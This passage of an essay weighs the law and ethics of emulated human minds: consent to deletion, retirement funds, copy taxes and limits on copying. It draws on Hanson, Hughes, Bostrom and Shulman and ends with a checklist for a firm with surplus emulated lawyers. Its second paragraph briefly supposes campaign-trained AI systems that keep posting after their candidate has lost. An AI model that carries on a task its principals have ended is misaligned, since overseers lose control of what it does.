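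In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic committed to keeping the weights (the learned numbers) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This is close to the storage proposal, but it preserves only the equivalent of last March's saved state, without anything a particular copy has gone through since.

In *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"*, Zack M. Davis welcomes archiving but admits he doesn't know precisely why it seems right. He complains that the list of propositions is too anthropomorphic, and gives the example of a political campaign that trains AI systems to argue with voters online. The systems keep posting after the candidate has lost, and because training has made them care about nothing else, being silenced might feel to them like being unable to breathe. A reply, evidently by one of the list's two authors, calls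 it "the wreckage of an abandoned book project" and defends reasoning by analogy as no worse than the alternatives.

Davis's example resembles the case of emulated workers whose employer selected or altered them until they lived for their jobs. For a worker who wants only to check leases, retirement at full speed might be the cruellest choice as well as the most expensive, and she might reasonably prefer to be paused until there are leases to check again.

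### What the law could require

A legislature might forbid deletion without the copy's present consent, require employers to fund a copy's retirement before creating her, guarantee every copy a minimum running time, or tax copying. The table compares the firm, which made 1,000 lawyers a year ago, with an office that does the same work on the hourly schedule. The office spends only about $600,000 a year on computing but creates and ends some 350,000 copies.

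| Rule | Cost to the firm | Cost to the hourly office |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion without present consent | At most about $770 a year, to store the 900 | About $300 a year for each year's refusals, if one copy in 1,000 refuses |
| Retirement fund of $317, paid before copying | $317,000 | $111 million a year |
| One guaranteed year at full speed | $15 million, which it has already spent | $5.3 billion a year |
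| Tax of $100 a copy | $100,000 | $35 million a year |

The consent rule costs employers almost nothing, because they can comply by storing every copy who refuses and never waking them. The rule therefore needs a retirement fund. The fund would add about 2 percent to the cost of a lawyer's first year, but it would make an hour-long copy, who costs $1.71 to run, almost 200 times as expensive. A legislature that didn't want to abolish short-lived copies could let employers buy insurance instead. If one copy in 1,000 refused to end, a premium of 32 cents a copy would pay for her retirement. Employers would pay less if fewer copies refused, so someone independent would have to ask copies whether they consent to end.

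The idea of a guaranteed running time appears in *neuroethics in the era of advanced consciousness technologies* (2014), a blog post about a woman, Alice, who makes a working backup of herself. The post treats Alice as the backup's parent but, since the backup is already an adult, suggests she may owe it only somewhere to run and enough money for a period fixed by law or custom. Such a law would have to specify a speed as well as a period. Otherwise, an employer could satisfy a guarantee of one calendar year by running a copy at one-thousandth speed, and the copy would experience only about nine hours. Speaking to Gizmodo, Sandberg also asked whether an emulation has a right to live in real time.

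Hanson preferred taxing copies to banning them, but he meant the money for humans who lost out, so the tax would not help surplus copies. It would be more useful to them if the state spent the money on rescuing copies whose custodians had failed.

### Why a right to keep running needs a limit on copying

Suppose the state promised to run every retired copy and set aside $300 billion a year, enough for 20 million at full speed. If 1,000 lawyers each copied themselves once a day, and all their copies did the same, there would be more than 20 million by the fifteenth day. Running them at one-thousandth speed would delay the shortfall by about ten days. Even if the state only stored them, the budget would fall short on the twenty-ninth day.

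*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* describes such claims as "effectively insatiable". It also argues that minds who could live for a long time but usually die young may have an especially strong claim to more life, which the state couldn't easily dismiss. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that a universal safety net would soon require rules on reproduction for digital minds, but would require them for humans only in the very long run.

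Requiring whoever makes a copy to pay for her retirement first would limit copying without a quota, because nobody could create a claim without also providing the money to meet it. Making the employer liable afterwards would work less well, because an employer who needs to get rid of 900 workers may be about to go bankrupt.

### Hanson and Hughes on regulation

The bioethicist James Hughes attacked Hanson's 1994 essay in a book, and the two argued about it by email in spring 2006. Hughes wanted limits on copying, minimum wages, and a law reserving at least 30 percent of every upload's computing time for its own use. That last rule would save some of the lawyers' jobs, because if the firm needed 100 lawyers working all the time, it would need 143 under the rule.

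Hanson replied that rules that raised wages a lot would prevent most uploads from existing, and he thinks it is good to create people whose lives are worth living. Hughes answered that only people who exist have rights. I think Hughes has the stronger argument about surplus workers, because the 900 exist and have something to lose, while a lawyer whom the firm never starts loses nothing. But someone who agrees with Hanson could still accept a retirement fund, since a 2 percent increase in cost would prevent few long-lived copies from existing.

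Hanson's argument about evasion is harder to answer. Suppose hardware for one upload costs $1 a year and the legal wage is $100. John Smith wants to start a business that needs 10,000 workers, who would legally cost him $1 million a year. Making 10,000 copies of himself would cost $10,000 a year, plus the cost of hiding the computers. His copies won't report him. To stop him, the authorities would have to inspect every computer capable of running an upload efficiently, in every country. Hanson and Hughes agreed that this would take global governance. Hughes hoped that technology would make enforcement cheap. He said that he broke the speed limit every day and had received two tickets in ten years, but that a tracker in every car could catch everybody.

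John's temptation comes from the hundredfold gap between the legal wage and the real cost. A fund of $317 for a lawyer who costs $15,000 a year creates hardly any temptation, so ordinary audits might be enough. The gap is nearly 200-fold for hour-long copies, which would also be the easiest to hide. The insurance premium would be much easier to enforce because it adds only about a fifth to the cost of an hour.

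Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would have to monitor privately owned computers. To protect privacy, they suggest a digital inspector that reports any crime and then discards its memory of the visit. If the inspector were a copy made for this purpose, it too would be short-lived, and the law would have to require its consent as well.

In a later post, *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, Hanson argues against strong limits on reproduction. He thinks that human culture is drifting in ways that will shrink the population, and that competition among fast-multiplying digital minds would select for cultures that work. He also says that tightly controlling such minds looks a lot like slavery. These are reasons to let copies run their own lives, and perhaps to allow a great many of them, but not to let employers create them without paying for what happens afterwards.

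### A checklist for the firm

1. Save every lawyer's latest state with at least two independent custodians, and start no more copies from last March's saved state.
2. Tell all 1,000 lawyers that the work has fallen, what the firm can afford, and what each choice would mean for them.
3. Share out the remaining work among those who want it. Offer the others retraining, or a move to a client or competitor with their latest state.
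4. Put at least $315,000 into a trust that the firm's creditors can't reach, so that every lawyer without work can have one day a year.
5. Let each of them choose between those yearly days, a pause until a date she sets, and running on with money she or somebody else provides. Pause anyone who won't choose, because the firm can undo a pause.
6. For every pause, record the waking date, who has to wake her, where the money will come from, and who takes over if a custodian fails.
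7. Delete a lawyer only with her free and informed consent at the time.
8. Pay for the next copy's retirement before making her.
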